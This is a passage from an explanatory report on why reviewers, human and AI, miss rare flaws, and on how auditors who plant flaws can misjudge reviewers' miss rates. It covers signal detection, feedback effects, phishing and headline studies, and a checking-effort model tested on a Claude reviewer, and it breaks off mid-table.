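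One explanation is that observers lean towards calling an item harmless before they examine it. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, people accumulate evidence about an item until they have enough to call it a target or a distractor (a harmless item), and low prevalence moves their starting point towards "distractor". They then need more evidence and time to recognise a target, and less to dismiss a harmless item. Observers can therefore look straight at a rare target and miss it if they reach "distractor" first.

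Such misses are common, according to *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The guide reports that when targets are rare, people often look at one without identifying it, and search less persistently before deciding that nothing is there.

Researchers can also rule out early quitting by using rapid serial presentation, in which pictures appear one after another at a fixed pace and the observer does not decide when to stop. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used two versions of this method, along with an ordinary search with eye-tracking, to compare perceptual failure with early quitting and wrong key presses as causes of misses. The researchers concluded that people sometimes fail to perceive rare targets, in passive viewing as well as active search.

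People can also quit searching earlier when targets tend to appear quickly. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters controlled how soon a target could be found by adding it to the display partway through the search. When targets appeared after about two seconds, observers inspected fewer items before answering "absent" than when targets appeared after about four. Their "absent" answers also came more than three seconds, or 25%, sooner than in a control experiment without the manipulation. A reviewer's stopping point may therefore depend on how quickly flaws usually turn up as well as how often.

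### Weaker guidance of attention

People searching for a red pen look at red things first. If rarity weakened this guidance of attention, they would take longer to reach a rare target and would often give up before reaching it.

The evidence that low prevalence weakens guidance is mixed for searches with a single kind of target. In the wave experiment, the time observers took to find a target didn't vary with prevalence, which counts against weaker guidance. Ishibashi and colleagues found slower detection at 6% prevalence than at 50% or 94%, but the effect was much smaller than the effect on "absent" answers. This slowing could also occur without weaker guidance, because Zhang and Houpt's observers spent longer looking at a rare target once they had reached it.

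Weaker guidance is a more plausible explanation when people look for several things at once. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants searched for multiple targets that differed in how often they appeared. The rarer a target was, the more slowly they found it and the more often they missed it. The researchers concluded that people rank targets and search for some in preference to others. This could help explain why Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed the rarest targets most often in a search that also contained common ones. The evidence for weaker guidance is indirect, because slower responses could mean either that attention arrived late or that the judgment took longer.

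Document reviewers are more like these participants than like someone looking for a single shape, because they may check for false claims, missing evidence, arithmetic mistakes and invented citations at the same time. If people look most for the flaws they find most often, a reviewer who mostly finds arithmetic mistakes will look at the numbers first and may never check a citation.

### Guessing after the search has ended

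In Wolfe and Van Wert's model, a person who stops without finding a target always answers "absent", so every false alarm must come from mistaking a harmless item for a target. *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people also answer "present" without having seen a target. Observers could click on the target or, if they hadn't seen one, press a separate "present" button. They used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment that contained no targets.

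A later experiment at Michigan State University examined how people make such guesses. Forty undergraduates searched 24 rotated letters for a T among Ls, with targets in 10%, 50% or 90% of displays. On two thirds of trials, the display vanished after five or ten fixations (pauses between eye movements), and the students had to answer. They falsely reported a target more often both when targets were common and when they had seen less of the display.

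The same pattern appeared when students chose to answer before the cutoff. They wrongly said "present" on 7.5% of these trials in the five-fixation condition and 4.3% in the ten-fixation condition, but on only 1.3% of trials with no limit. If they had been mistaking harmless letters for targets, those who looked at more letters would have made more false alarms, not fewer.

The researchers compared the students' guesses with a simple estimate of the chance that a target was still hidden. At 10% prevalence, each of the 24 letters has about a 0.4% chance of being the target, and the estimate multiplies this by the number of letters a student hasn't inspected. The guesses followed the same pattern as the estimate, but students always guessed "present" less often than it predicted. They fell even further short of a fully rational guesser, because the estimate doesn't account for having found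 nothing so far. With 90% prevalence and half the display unseen, the estimate is 45%, while the correct probability is 82%. At low prevalence the two are almost the same.

When targets become rare, some of the drop in false alarms may come from people guessing less often rather than judging the items they inspect more strictly. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for targets without separate trials, and the target rate did not affect their false alarms. The researchers suggest that people had no reason to guess because they didn't have to give a verdict on each display. Most reviewers do have to give a verdict on each document, but an auditor can limit guessing by asking them to point to the flaw and counting a hit only when they point to the right one.

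### How strict a reviewer should be

Becoming stricter when targets are rare is partly sensible. If only one output in a hundred contains a flaw, a slightly odd sentence is much more likely to be harmless than if half of them do. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises total errors.

Suppose a reviewer's suspicion about an output is x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves. If the curves are equally wide, that much suspicion is e^(d′x) times as common among flawed outputs as among sound ones. Before reading, the odds that an output was flawed were p to 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. The reviewer should flag the output when the product of the two exceeds 1, and this happens when x is greater than

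c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At a prevalence of 50%, the best criterion is 0, midway between the curves. At 1%, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 is 4.6 ÷ 2, or 2.3. A lower d′ makes the best criterion more extreme, because a reviewer who is poor at telling flawed items from sound ones should rely more on prevalence.

The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly. Zhang and Houpt give a version for unequal costs. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is

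c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln k) / d′

In one condition, observers lost 50 points for either a miss or a false alarm. In another, they lost 900 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and they earned a larger reward for finding a target. Observers set a more lenient criterion when the penalty for a miss was larger, as the formula predicts.

#### How far people fall short

The published rates from three studies show how far people's criteria moved compared with the best possible change at equal costs.

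| | Change in prevalence | Actual change in c | Best change in c | Share of best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 50% to 2% | 0.78 | 1.04 | 75% |
| Ishibashi and colleagues | 94% to 6% | 0.9 | 1.53 | 59% |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 50% to about 1% | 0.44 | 3.4 | 13% |

The first two rows suggest that laboratory observers make about three fifths to three quarters of the best adjustment. Misjudging how rare targets are doesn't explain the shortfall. When Ishibashi and colleagues asked observers to estimate prevalence after each block, the average answers were 7%, 55% and 92%, close to the true 6%, 50% and 94%.

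As targets become rarer, observers can shift their criterion less than they should and still be too strict. When targets appeared in half the displays, Fleck and Mitroff's observers had a criterion (c) of 0.59 instead of the optimal 0, which would have been right for a prevalence of 10%. When prevalence was 10% they behaved as if it were 2.5%, and at 2% as if it were 0.6%. Zhang and Houpt also found that observers acted throughout as if targets were rarer than they were, though they warn that this result assumes the points were what observers really cared about. By contrast, Ishibashi and colleagues' observers were slightly too lenient at 6% prevalence, with a criterion that would have suited a prevalence of about 10%.

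The equal-cost assumption is wrong for mammograms, so the radiologists' apparent failure in that row reflects their priorities more than their mistakes. Their d′ in the clinic was about 1.4. At 1% prevalence, a reader with that d′ who weighed both errors equally would call almost every mammogram normal and miss more than 99% of cancers. The radiologists' actual criterion would be best if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

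The same formula shows why a mathematically ideal reviewer could be unsuitable for an audit. In the worked example, the prevalence a reviewer experiences falls from 5.5% in the audit to 0.5% in ordinary work, and the ideal criterion rises by about 1.0 if misses and false alarms count equally. The hypothetical reviewer's criterion rose by 0.6, roughly the same share of the ideal change as Ishibashi and colleagues' observers made. If she had adopted the ideal criterion for 0.5% prevalence, she would have missed 81% of the flaws. Employers who care more about misses than false alarms should want reviewers to be more lenient than the ideal criterion would make them.

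### What a change of criterion cannot describe

A change in c alone describes a reviewer who inspects everything as before but demands more evidence before reporting a flaw. It doesn't describe one who reads less, looks in the wrong places or answers from habit, because the strength of the evidence then has little effect on the verdict. An auditor who calculates d′ and c from final verdicts may not notice the difference between these reviewers.

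Suppose each AI output contains 20 claims, at most one of them wrong. When flaws are common, the reviewer checks 19 claims, recognises 85% of the wrong claims she checks, and objects to 0.3% of the sound ones. The table shows how her verdicts on whole outputs change if she raises her criterion for each claim by 0.4, checks only 15 claims, or does both.

| | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
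| Flaws common | 19% | 5.5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Stricter on each claim | 30% | 1.6% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Checks fewer claims | 36% | 4.4% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Stricter and checks fewer | 45% | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Stricter judgment raises measured d′ and checking fewer claims lowers it, so the two effects almost cancel when they occur together. The auditor would see d′ barely change and c rise from 0.4 to 1.1, and would probably blame the criterion alone. But persuading the reviewer to judge each claim as leniently as before would only reduce the miss rate from 45% to 36%. A steady d′, like the one in the wave experiment, is therefore compatible with people inspecting less, and response times or eye movements are needed to tell whether they did.

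An auditor who can't track reviewers' eye movements can plant both blatant and subtle flaws to help identify why reviewers miss rare ones. A stricter criterion for reporting flaws mostly makes a reviewer miss subtle flaws, because blatant ones still exceed it. A reviewer who skips a paragraph or clicks "approve" from habit misses blatant flaws too. If misses rise about as much for blatant flaws as for subtle ones when flaws become rare, the reviewer is probably leaving material unread or answering too quickly.

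## Feedback and the opposite effect of rarity

A stricter criterion, early quitting and habitual "no" answers all lead people to flag fewer items when targets are rare. In some tasks, though, rarity makes people flag more. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when clear examples of a category became scarce, people widened the category to include cases they had previously left out. If reviewers of AI outputs do the same, they will miss a larger share of flaws in a test with planted flaws than in ordinary work. Correcting for the low-prevalence effect would then move an auditor's estimate in the wrong direction.

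### When a category widens

In the first of seven experiments, 21 students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 350th dots and then stayed at 6%. By the last 200 dots, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier said were not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

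The shift occurred even when Levari and colleagues told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, when the drop came all at once, and when they asked students to judge each colour the same way throughout. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the shift but did not remove it. When the experimenters instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students called fewer dots blue. An auditor who plants flaws also raises prevalence, so reviewers who behaved like these students would tolerate more borderline flaws during the audit than before it.

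Students also widened the category when they judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. The last experiment is the most relevant to auditors because it used text. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals, averaging 25 words each, for scientific studies. Levari and colleagues had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from more than 350 other people. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

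This is good evidence that rarity can make people harsher on borderline text, but little evidence about whether they miss clear flaws. Each student saw only about two unethical proposals among the last 48. Levari and colleagues also didn't calculate d′ or c, because questions such as "Is this proposal acceptable?" have no objectively correct answer. The result therefore applies more naturally to flaws that are matters of degree, such as an overstated conclusion, than to a wrong date or an invented citation.

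### The same task with and without feedback

Levari and colleagues never told students whether their answers were right, whereas many visual search experiments give feedback after every trial. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference explained the opposite results. Each participant sorted 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped unannounced from 50% to 10% after the first 200. The experimenters counted a dot as blue if it came from the blue half of the range.

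After the drop, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Their d′ hardly changed, while c rose with feedback and fell without it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter. Without feedback, people became more lenient if they did that condition first, but stayed strict if they had just finished the feedback condition, which ended with 400 trials of rare targets.

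Other experiments confirm that feedback makes people stricter about calling something a rare target, but they give weaker evidence that people widen the category without feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 people label pictures of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles, in blocks of 80 where either 50% or 20% were melanomas. With feedback, people missed more melanomas when they were rarer. Without it, they missed fewer, but the difference was not significant. After a block with feedback, people were stricter in the next block if melanomas had been rare and more lenient if they had been common. Blocks without feedback had no significant influence on the next.

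Matching a face to an identity photo is a similar judgment, in which the rare target is a mismatch. According to Caruso and colleagues, Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found a prevalence effect only when people received feedback. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found that rare mismatches clearly shifted people's criterion when they received feedback on every answer or only on errors, but shifted it only slightly when they received none. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar result for fingerprint examiners, who missed more when targets were rare if they had feedback but showed no shift in either direction without it.

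The evidence that people widen a category when examples of it become rare comes mostly from tasks where the boundary is a matter of opinion, such as where purple ends and blue begins. Whether two photographs show the same person, or two fingerprints match, is a matter of fact. A reviewer who checks facts without feedback may therefore show little change when flaws become rare, while one who judges tone or fairness may become harsher.

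### Why feedback might reverse the effect

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their judgments steady by tracking how often they answer "yes" and how often they make errors. They always have a rough idea of their "yes" rate, but they can count their errors only if someone points them out.

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are flawed, she flags 425. If only 1% are flawed, she flags about 58. She notices the drop, but without feedback she can't tell whether the outputs have improved or she has become too reluctant to flag them. If she suspects she has become too reluctant, she will start to flag borderline cases.

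If she gets feedback on every output, she learns of 100 misses and 25 false alarms when half of the outputs are flawed. When 1% are flawed, she learns of two misses and about 50 false alarms. Nearly all of the mistakes she hears about are now false alarms, so she demands more evidence before flagging anything, even though her false alarm rate has not changed.

This explanation fits the experiments, but it has a weakness. The students in Levari and colleagues' study widened the category even after the experimenters told them that blue dots would become less common. They therefore had no obvious reason to doubt their run of "not blue" answers. Lyu and colleagues reply that people often fail to adjust properly for how common something is, even when they know.

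Range-frequency theory offers another explanation, in which people judge each item by comparing it with others they have seen recently. A purplish-blue dot looks bluer among purple dots than among blue ones. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), describe a test of this idea that Levari published in 2022. The widening of the category shrank or disappeared when its examples became more extreme as well as rarer. If reviewers also judge by comparison, an auditor who plants blatant flaws could make mild natural flaws look acceptable, whatever the planting rate. The theory treats the adjustment as automatic, but Albrecht and Spektor point out that people widen the category when they judge women's body size and not when they judge men's, which suggests that social expectations also matter.

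Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on correctly labelled examples from two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. On a test set where that category was rare, the network missed 39% of the rare items and almost never mistook a common item for a rare one. This resembles the low-prevalence effect and is what one would expect of a system that, like people given feedback, can learn from its errors.

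### Visual search without feedback

Visual search complicates this explanation because misses there often rise without feedback, as they did for Fleck and Mitroff's observers. In Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average criterion shift is still at least 0.8 standard deviations after subtracting the estimated contribution of feedback.

The most detailed comparison of kinds of feedback is in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022). Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each contained a hazard, such as a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other. Each row of the table describes a different group of 16 drivers.

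| Feedback | Missed at 50% | Missed at 4% | Rise in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16% | 26% | 0.40 |
| None after individual answers | 24% | 27% | 0.13 |

The changes in the last row were not statistically significant. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed the same data using ratings of how dangerous each clip looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated the rating at which people called a clip a hazard half the time. At low prevalence, this threshold rose significantly, by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 with none. Caruso and colleagues, however, describe the reanalysis as finding an effect only with feedback. Song and Wolfe found no sign that people widened the category of hazards.

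Kosovicheva and colleagues told the group in the last row that hazards would be rare and showed them their overall percentage of correct answers every 60 trials. At 4% prevalence, someone who missed every hazard and raised no false alarms would score 96%, so a high score could have reassured people that their "no" answers were right. This could explain why they didn't become more lenient. Song and Wolfe suggest another reason, that road scenes vary too much to produce the widening seen with simple colours.

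In Cox's experiments, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. They searched for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% or 20% of displays. When targets were rare, the 106 people with feedback also spent less time searching before they answered "absent". The 98 people without feedback did not reliably change their search times, but they made more false alarms. Cox interprets this as concept change in visual search. But people who had simply become more lenient should also have missed fewer targets, so some of the extra false alarms may reflect guessing or poorer discrimination. The 2026 conference abstract gives no error rates, and a prevalence of 20% is far above the natural flaw rate in most reviews.

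The search experiments suggest that rarity raises misses less without feedback, and sometimes not at all. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting leukaemia cells in which neither novices nor experts shifted their criterion significantly without feedback, so expertise doesn't seem to restore the effect.

### Which way an audit is biased

Most people who review AI outputs never learn that an output they passed was flawed, because nobody checks it again. They may still learn about their false alarms if a colleague investigates a flagged output and finds nothing wrong. On Lyu and colleagues' account, hearing only about false alarms should make a reviewer more reluctant to flag outputs. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest is the road-hazard experiment in which participants were told only about their misses, the reverse of this case.

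An auditor could also give feedback on planted flaws alone. Lyu and colleagues mention inserting known cases into experts' work for this purpose, but wrote in 2021 that the effects of such intermittent feedback were unknown. The table shows how misses should change when flaws become rarer, as they do when an auditor stops planting them.

| Feedback to the reviewer | Items judged one at a time | Targets hidden in a larger scene |
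|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer misses or no change (tested) | More misses or no change (tested) |
| On planted items only | Unclear (not tested above) | Probably more misses, but a smaller rise than with full feedback (partly tested) |
| On all items | More misses (tested) | More misses, with the largest rise (tested) |

The "partly tested" entry relies on the group that was told about every missed hazard, but an auditor can tell reviewers only about the planted flaws they missed. No entry comes from an experiment on AI outputs. Judging whether a one-line answer is polite resembles the ethics-board task, while looking for a wrong figure in a ten-page report is a search task. Many reviewers do both, since they have to find a doubtful passage and then decide whether it counts as a flaw.

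The direction of the bias changes what the auditor should conclude. In the worked example, the reviewer became stricter once the planting stopped, and her miss rate doubled from 20% to 40%. Suppose instead that she becomes slightly more lenient when flaws are rare, so that her c falls from 0.4 to 0.2. She then misses about 15% of the 50 natural flaws and catches about 43. The auditor divides 43 by 0.8 and estimates that there were 54 flaws in the outputs and that about 11 escaped, when only about seven did. If the auditor had raised the measured miss rate to allow for the low-prevalence effect, the estimate would have been even further off.

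The auditor can get a hint about which way the reviewer's threshold has shifted from false alarms, because the auditor can check flagged outputs by hand. The reviewer flagged 473 sound outputs during the audit. In the following month, without planted flaws, she would flag about 130 if she had come to need more evidence before flagging, as in the original example, and about 740 if she had come to need less.

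## Whether the effect holds for text, code, arguments and AI reviewers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people searching pictures for targets such as tools in simulated baggage, cancers on mammograms or a T among Ls. The only material people had to read was the ethics-board proposals. An auditor of written work needs to know whether people also miss a larger share of wrong claims, bad arguments or bugs when these are rare. Researchers have varied the share of phishing emails and of false headlines, and one experiment varied the error rate that an AI reviewer expected. For code and long documents, the case for the effect depends mostly on which of its causes carry over from pictures to reading.

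### How reviewing text differs from searching a picture

Weaker guidance of attention is probably a minor cause of misses in text, except for flaws with a recognisable look, such as a misspelled word. Screeners can learn the shape of a gun in an X-ray, but a wrong revenue figure looks just like a right one, so a reviewer has to compare it with the accounts. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away private information such as passwords, fall somewhere in between. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* reports that people did worst on the phishing emails that most resembled genuine ones.

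Checking a claim also takes longer than looking at an object. Skipping the last few objects in a display saves a second or so, but skipping the last few claims in a report may save half an hour, so reviewers are more tempted to quit early. They can also save effort by skimming. Eye-tracking can show whether an observer looked at the corner of a suitcase, but it can't show whether a reader checked a sentence their eyes passed over.

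Prevalence is harder to define in documents, because one document can hold several flaws. Suppose 1% of the claims in an AI system's reports are wrong and each report contains 20 claims. About 18% of the reports then contain at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.99²⁰). If an auditor plants one wrong claim in 5% of the reports, the share of flawed reports rises from 18% to about 22%, while the share of wrong claims rises only from 1% to 1.25%. Experiments with at most one target per display can't show which of these rates a reviewer responds to, or whether finding one flaw makes her stop looking or read the rest more suspiciously.

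A stricter criterion should carry over to any judgment of degree, such as whether a conclusion is overstated. It should matter less for facts the reviewer looks up, since a figure either matches its source or doesn't. Habitual "no" answers are a risk mainly where people approve short items quickly.

### Phishing emails

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the experiment most like a typical audit. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, the same kind of curve that Mitroff and Biggs found in their smartphone game.

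In the rarest condition, 1%, each participant met only three attacks. The security company Kaspersky gives the sample as 33 students. If they were split evenly, the 1% group had 11 people, who met 33 attacks between them. Even if every attack were an independent test, a 50% miss rate on 33 attacks would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. Three prevalence levels are also too few to tell a logarithmic curve from other curves that steepen as prevalence nears zero.

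Sawyer and Hancock concluded that as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to fall for those that remain, which they called the "prevalence paradox". Suppose a filter cuts the phishing emails that reach a company from 2,000 to 100, and the staff's miss rate rises from 20% to 40% as a result. Successful attacks fall from 400 to 40, a tenfold reduction instead of the twentyfold one expected if the miss rate had stayed the same. The same reasoning applies to people who review the outputs of an AI system that is getting better.

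A later attempt to replicate the finding failed. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, and randomly assigned participants to a phishing rate of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%. The miss rate, sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that prevalence has no effect, because comparisons between separate groups are noisy, especially when each person in the rarest condition sees only a few phishing emails. But it does suggest that the effect isn't large and reliable enough to appear in every experiment on emails.

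In one of the three experiments in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found that low phishing prevalence reduced people's sensitivity (d′), whereas in visual search it mainly shifts the criterion. Unequal variances in the signal and noise distributions are unlikely to explain the drop, since a stricter criterion would then probably raise the calculated d′. Careless reading is a better explanation, because checking less of the material lowers d′.

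Sarno and Neider's participants were also close to guessing in all three experiments, though they were overconfident and found the task easy. Their miss rate therefore mostly reflects how often they answered "phishing". If an auditor's reviewers perform this badly, their inability to tell flawed items from sound ones is a bigger problem than prevalence.

Frequent phishing can also affect how people judge emails after it has ended. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) tested participants on emails of which 20% were phishing, trained them with 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, then tested them again at 20%. Those who had trained with more phishing caught more of it in the final test, but they also wrongly flagged more genuine emails. All groups faced the same prevalence in that test, so the difference must come from the training. People who trained at 75% also had more practice with phishing emails,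 which could explain some of their extra hits, but practice alone shouldn't make them more suspicious of genuine emails. In later experiments, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, 2023) found that more frequent phishing in training affected both sensitivity and response bias.

The phishing experiments suggest that readers miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the increase. They also don't show whether readers become stricter about what they flag, read less carefully, or both.

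### False headlines and lies

Deciding whether a headline is true is more like comparing two fingerprints than searching a suitcase, because the item to judge is already in front of the reader. Judgments of this kind about images depend on prevalence. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people missed 29% of targets when targets made up half of the pairs and 13% when targets were more common. Trainees missed about as many as novices. In Epping, Caplin and colleagues' *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the images showed one.

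The effect also seems to hold for news headlines. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes a large preregistered survey experiment and a replication in which participants were paid for accuracy. Participants read a news feed of either mostly true or mostly false headlines, and they made more errors on whichever type was less common. When false headlines were rare, for example, participants were more likely to believe them.

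They also made these errors faster. This fits the accumulation account of visual search, in which rarity moves a person's starting point towards "harmless". A reader who starts close to "true" needs little evidence to accept a false headline, so she does it before she has thought about it much. The researchers' computational model also suggests that people's intuitive first responses work like a Bayesian prior, an estimate of how likely a headline is to be true before they read it.

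Orchinik (2024) reports in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, the master's thesis in which this work began, that these intuitions carry over into new settings. Orchinik argues that they are a sensible adaptation, since most news that Americans read is true. Even a sensible adaptation is a problem for an auditor, because a reviewer who adapts to a batch full of planted flaws will judge differently from one who has adapted to ordinary work. The experiment compared two lopsided feeds, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for what happens when 1% of claims are false.

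#### A model in which the miss rate stays the same

Research on lie detection offers a rival prediction. The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed a model in which people have a stable "truth bias", a tendency to believe what others tell them. If the bias doesn't change with the number of lies, people judge a constant share of true statements correctly and a constant share of lies correctly. Their overall accuracy then depends only on the mix:

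accuracy = (1 − p) × share of truths believed + p × share of lies detected

Suppose people believe 80% of true statements and detect 40% of lies. Their accuracy is 60% when half of the statements are lies and 76% when 10% are. Accuracy rises linearly as lies become rarer, but the miss rate stays at 60%. If reviewers behaved like this, an auditor could plant any number of flaws and apply the measured miss rate to ordinary work without correcting for how common the planted flaws were.

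Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell this model from the low-prevalence effect. If the miss rate rose from 60% to 75% when only 10% of statements were lies, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%, accuracy would be 74.5% instead of 76%. A study of lie detection could easily fail to notice this difference, although the number of undetected lies would be 25% higher. Researchers who want to know whether truth bias is fixed therefore have to measure accuracy on lies separately from accuracy on truths, and compare it across different rates of lying.

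The two predictions may apply to different situations. People who hear a few unrelated statements and never learn how many were lies have no reason to change their bias, but a reviewer who reads hundreds of outputs from one AI system soon gets an idea of how reliable it is. In the headline experiments, people's bias did shift when they read a feed that was mostly true or mostly false. Wei's email results are consistent with a fixed bias, but also with a shift too small for the experiment to detect. The headline results are the better guide for repeated review of similar items.

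### How much checking is worthwhile

Most of these tasks use short items, so they are weak evidence of how thoroughly someone checks a long one. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, measured checking directly in 122 children aged four to seven. Children who had heard false statements gathered more evidence before accepting a claim on a new subject than children who had heard only true ones, and the more false statements they had heard, the more they checked. If adults do the same, a reviewer who meets many planted flaws will check more thoroughly than in ordinary work.

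*Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo, offers a mathematical account of why this happens. Lijo considers a worker who receives a draft from an AI system and decides how many minutes, V, to spend checking it. The draft contains a flaw with probability q. If there is a flaw, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. The formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where to look, so each further minute finds less than the one before. If κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of flaws and ten minutes finds 86%.

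A flaw costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and c minutes if it escapes. Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The saving is the chance that there is a flaw, times the chance of finding it in that minute, times the c − R minutes saved by finding it. The worker should stop when this equals one minute, which gives the best checking time:

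V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the flaw rate q, so each tenfold fall in q cuts checking by about 2.3κ minutes until q reaches the threshold q†. Below q†, checking isn't worth the time.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped flaw takes up 600 minutes, so the threshold is 0.85%. The table applies the formula to several flaw rates, including the 5.5% and 0.5% from the worked example.

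| Flaw rate | Best checking time | Missed | Escaped flaws per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 8.5 |
| 5.5% | 9.4 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

Above the threshold, the number of escaped flaws per 1,000 drafts is constant, because a worker who checks sensibly works faster as the drafts improve. The miss rate is q† divided by q, so it doubles whenever the flaw rate halves. Higher stakes reduce the miss rate at every flaw rate without changing this proportion. If an escaped flaw caused a loss of 6,000 minutes, the worker would miss 1.5% of flaws at a flaw rate of 5.5% and 17% at a rate of 0.5%, still an elevenfold difference.

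This relation is steeper than any in the laboratory data on visual search. Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed three times as many targets when prevalence fell 25-fold. The difference arises partly because people in experiments make smaller adjustments than the ideal, and partly because Lijo's worker has no criterion. The model has no false alarms, so rarity can affect misses only by reducing effort.

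The model also assumes that a draft contains at most one flaw and that the worker decides in advance how long to check. When Lijo tried different detection curves, the logarithmic rule no longer held. His more general result still held, that a worker who believes flaws are rarer never checks longer and never lets fewer flaws through.

In the model, a worker's effort depends on the flaw rate they expect, whatever the true rate is. In Lijo's example, someone who expects a tenth of the true rate spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and lets ten times as many flaws through. The loss is 33.5 minutes per draft once the extra flaws are counted. Someone who expects ten times the true rate loses only about 7 minutes, all on unnecessary checking. Planting flaws therefore distorts a measured miss rate only to the extent that the reviewer notices or guesses that flaws have become more common.

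### An AI reviewer that expected too few errors

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer because an experimenter can set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it is. Each draft was a one-page brief with nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't already know them. Each draft had either no errors or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped.

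The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a smaller Claude model wrote drafts for part of the study. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure in the brief. It was told that each lookup takes 3 minutes and each escaped error loses 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600).

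In the first experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 flawed drafts at each level. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points and each later one added about eight or nine on average, whereas the detection formula predicts gains that keep shrinking. The formula still fitted better than a straight line, but it matched the results only roughly. With the fitted κ of 3.1 lookups, it predicts catch rates of 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups.

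In the second experiment, the reviewer learned the true error rate and chose how much to check. It made more lookups when errors were more common, but in 96% of the 120 reviews it looked up either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. It checked every figure in 54% of the reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% and above. The reviewer seems to have weighed a full check against the expected loss from an error and ignored the options in between, although a single lookup would have been slightly better than none even at 2%.

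The third experiment varied the expected error rate but kept the real one fixed. The reviewer checked the same 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, under different instructions.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs with an uncorrected error | Planted errors missed |
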